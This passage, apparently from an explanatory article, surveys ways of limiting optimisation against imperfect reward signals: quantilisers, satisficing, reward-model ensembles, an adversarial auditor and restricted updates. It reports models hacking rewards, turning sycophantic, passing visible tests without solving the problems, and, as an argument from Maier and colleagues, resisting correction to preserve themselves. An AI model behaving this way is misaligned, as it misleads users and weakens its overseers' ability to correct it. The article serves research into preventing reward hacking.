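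*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, instead proposes penalising changes in how often a policy visits each situation. Kwa and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective. The proposed penalty would treat the robot's move to the laboratory as a large change, but it requires estimating how often each policy visits each situation, which is much harder than obtaining the probability of the next token. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence has the same weakness under heavy-tailed errors even when it compares visits rather than actions.

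### Why satisficing sets no limit by itself

Satisficing means accepting any candidate that meets a set standard. The highest-scoring candidate meets any standard that some candidate can meet, so satisficing still permits the choice a maximiser would make. If an assistant is told to earn at least $1,000, both a modest, honest plan and the most profitable fraud it could devise would satisfy the instruction. The choice between them depends on how the assistant selects among acceptable plans.

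One way is to draw candidates from the base policy at random and take the first acceptable one. For the policy with one faulty output in 1,000, the results depend heavily on the standard:

| Lowest acceptable score | Share of outputs accepted | Chance of a faulty output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | −0.8 |

A standard of 2 works very well here. With a standard of 4, however, almost no legitimate output qualifies, so the search continues until it finds a faulty one that does.

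Kwa and colleagues study the same procedure for independent errors. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they find that if the errors have a heavy enough tail, the gain from raising the standard eventually disappears. A designer who chooses a standard by its score alone does not know how selective it will be.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser fixes how selective the search is instead of the score it must reach. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

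To build a quantiliser, the designer starts with a trusted distribution, such as the actions people take in a given job, and ranks the options in it by the proxy objective. The quantiliser then draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it draws from the top-scoring 1% of actions people would have taken.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Selection removes some candidates and multiplies the probability of the others by 1/q, so no candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the harm from each candidate is zero or more, then

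average harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × average harm before selection

This holds whatever the proxy's errors look like, including when they have heavy tails or when the worst candidates have the highest scores. With one faulty output in 1,000, the chance of choosing a fault is at most 1/q times 0.1%:

| Fraction q | Chance of a faulty output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
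| 1% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −1.0 |

Best-of-10,000 almost always chooses a faulty output, but it is also much more selective. A fairer comparison for q = 1% is best-of-100, which has the same guarantee because it can make no candidate more than 100 times as likely. Its chance of choosing a faulty output is also about 10%. The safety comes from limiting how much any candidate's probability can grow. The satisficer in the previous table has such a limit too, because it is a quantiliser whose q depends on where the scores fall.

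Among all methods with this guarantee, the quantiliser gets the highest average proxy score. It gives the highest-scoring candidates as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one. Any method that exceeded the limit for some candidate would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that candidate. So a designer who knows only how harmful the trusted distribution is cannot optimise the proxy harder without losing the guarantee.

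The multiplier can still be too large. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 1% could cause one in every 10,000. The multiplier also compounds with repeated use, so quantilising three steps of a plan separately at q = 10% can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely. Quantilising the whole plan at once avoids this compounding, but then the trusted distribution must contain good whole plans.

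The method also has the same fault that Cohen and colleagues found in KL penalties. If the trusted distribution is a learned imitation of people, the guarantee only limits harm relative to the imitation. An action that people never take might have a probability of one in 10,000 under the imitation, and a quantiliser could raise that to 1%.

Choosing an answer this way is easy when a developer can draw many samples, for example by drawing 1,000, ranking them, and picking one of the top ten at random. Training a network to behave like a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment under a Forethought newsletter. Quantilising also makes a system much less capable on hard tasks. With q = 1%, a solution that occurs once in a billion attempts can become at most 100 times more likely, or one in 10 million, so the quantiliser will rarely find it.

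### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another approach lowers scores that may be wrong, without changing the search. A developer can train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a score may be wrong. Suppose three models give summary A scores of 7, 7 and 6, and summary B scores of 10, 10 and 2. B has the higher average, but a pessimistic search compares the lowest scores and chooses A.

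*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on ensembles of reward models. In Gao's gold-and-proxy setting, Coste and colleagues (2024) tested optimising against the lowest score in the ensemble and against a score reduced when the models disagreed. Both methods were meant to make the policy conservative where the models differed, and the ensembles reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploit misleading features when every model in the ensemble rewards them. For example, if all three models in an ensemble overrate long summaries, a long but useless summary might score 9 from each, and using the lowest score would not reveal the error.

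Ensembles require developers to train several reward models and run all of them during optimisation. Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs only one. Their form of policy-gradient training compares each answer's score with a baseline, which is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. A small error in a score does little harm unless it moves the answer to the wrong side of that average. Training then reinforces an answer it should have discouraged.

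The method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an answer across the average. This distance is

Δ = |A| / D

where A is the answer's score minus the group average, and D measures how far the answer's features, as the reward model represents them, differ from the group's average features. Each update is then multiplied by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the designer wants to allow for. With ε = 0.1, an answer with A = 0.5 and D = 2 has Δ = 0.25, and its update shrinks to 60%. An answer with A = 0.1 and the same features has Δ = 0.05, and its multiplier is −1. The update then goes the other way, because the worst allowed error would have put the answer below the average.

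Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and instruction-following. In most settings it won more comparisons than any of the several alternatives, which included an ensemble. They used a gold reward model to judge the comparisons, so the test would miss errors that the gold model shared with the proxy. The method also accounts only for errors in how the final layer weighs the features. If the earlier layers represent a false summary and a true one identically, no change to the final layer can separate them.

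### An auditor and a restricted update

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for exploits before the main training begins. They train one model, the hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a second model, the auditor. They train the auditor to recognise the hacker's exploits from the reward model's activations. During the main training, they multiply each reward by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the auditor rates an exploit more likely.

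They compared this with other methods on three open models of 7 or 8 billion weights. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy measures how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and test gaming measures how often it exploited visible tests instead of solving a programming problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Programs correct on hidden tests |
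|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced sycophancy by 13.8 percentage points and helpfulness by 9.1 points. The auditor removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had added and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's exploits, without an auditor, helped less, lowering sycophancy to 43.1% and test gaming to 32.3%.

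These large gains suggest that better information about exploits can help more than a general limit on the search. However, they come from one group's experiments on fairly small models, and the auditor still missed many exploits in programming. The auditor also stays fixed during the main training, so a policy might find an exploit that the hacker never tried. The multiplication works as intended only for positive rewards, because moving a suspicious answer's score from −2 towards zero would raise it.

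Deng and colleagues limit the directions in which training can change the weights. They first train the model briefly on examples without the loophole and record the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they discard the part of each update that falls outside those directions.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
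| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Updates restricted to ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the runs included a small KL penalty, but the ordinary run still failed. The restriction worked for two full passes, although the study is preliminary and used one model of 3 billion weights. The restriction depends on having clean examples that already contain the useful directions. A skill that requires the weights to move in other directions would be hard to learn this way.

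### Can anyone set the limit beforehand?

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. In the theorems on Goodhart's law, the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of the error and the true goal. Nobody can measure either tail when the goal can't be written down, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful.

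They add that a strongly optimised system would tend to preserve itself and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any goal. If humans lost control as a result, nobody could return to an earlier stage and stop there. They suggest ending training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's size so that it cannot be optimised past some point.

Caution is justified where harm would be irreversible, but the case for a particular limit is weaker. If nobody can locate the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough or ten times larger than necessary. Ignorance about the tails does not make the harmful case the likely one, although Maier and colleagues call it a plausible default. Smaller models are not reliably safer either. Smaller reward models were easier to exploit in Gao's experiments, and smaller policies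 over-optimised more when Rafailov and colleagues trained them directly on comparisons.

Limiting optimisation can also make a system less useful, as the lost helpfulness in Beigi's experiment shows. Marklund and colleagues, whose Goldilocks' Law says that some limited amount of optimisation can be beneficial, acknowledge that constraining a system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. They call reducing the risk without this loss an important open problem. A developer who stops far too early may give up most of the system's intended benefit, and competitors may keep optimising.

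For ordinary, reversible harms, developers can find a good stopping point during the search by having people check samples or by using tests the policy has not seen. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes, but they needed gold scores from earlier runs, so they still had to do a series of smaller searches in place of the search for the peak.

The quantiliser's guarantee lets a designer calculate a different kind of limit before the search begins. Suppose people doing a job cause a certain harm in one decision in 100,000, and the designer will tolerate one in 1,000. Setting q to 1% keeps the harm within that tolerance, and the designer doesn't need to know anything about the proxy's errors. This probably won't be the best-performing setting, and the limit applies to only one choice at a time.

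The calculation still depends on knowing the usual rate of harm. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one decision in 100,000, a designer needs a record of about 300,000 decisions in which it never occurred. Banks and hospitals may have such records for familiar mistakes. For a disaster that has never happened, no record of ordinary decisions would be long enough, and the designer has to rely on an argument about how it could happen.
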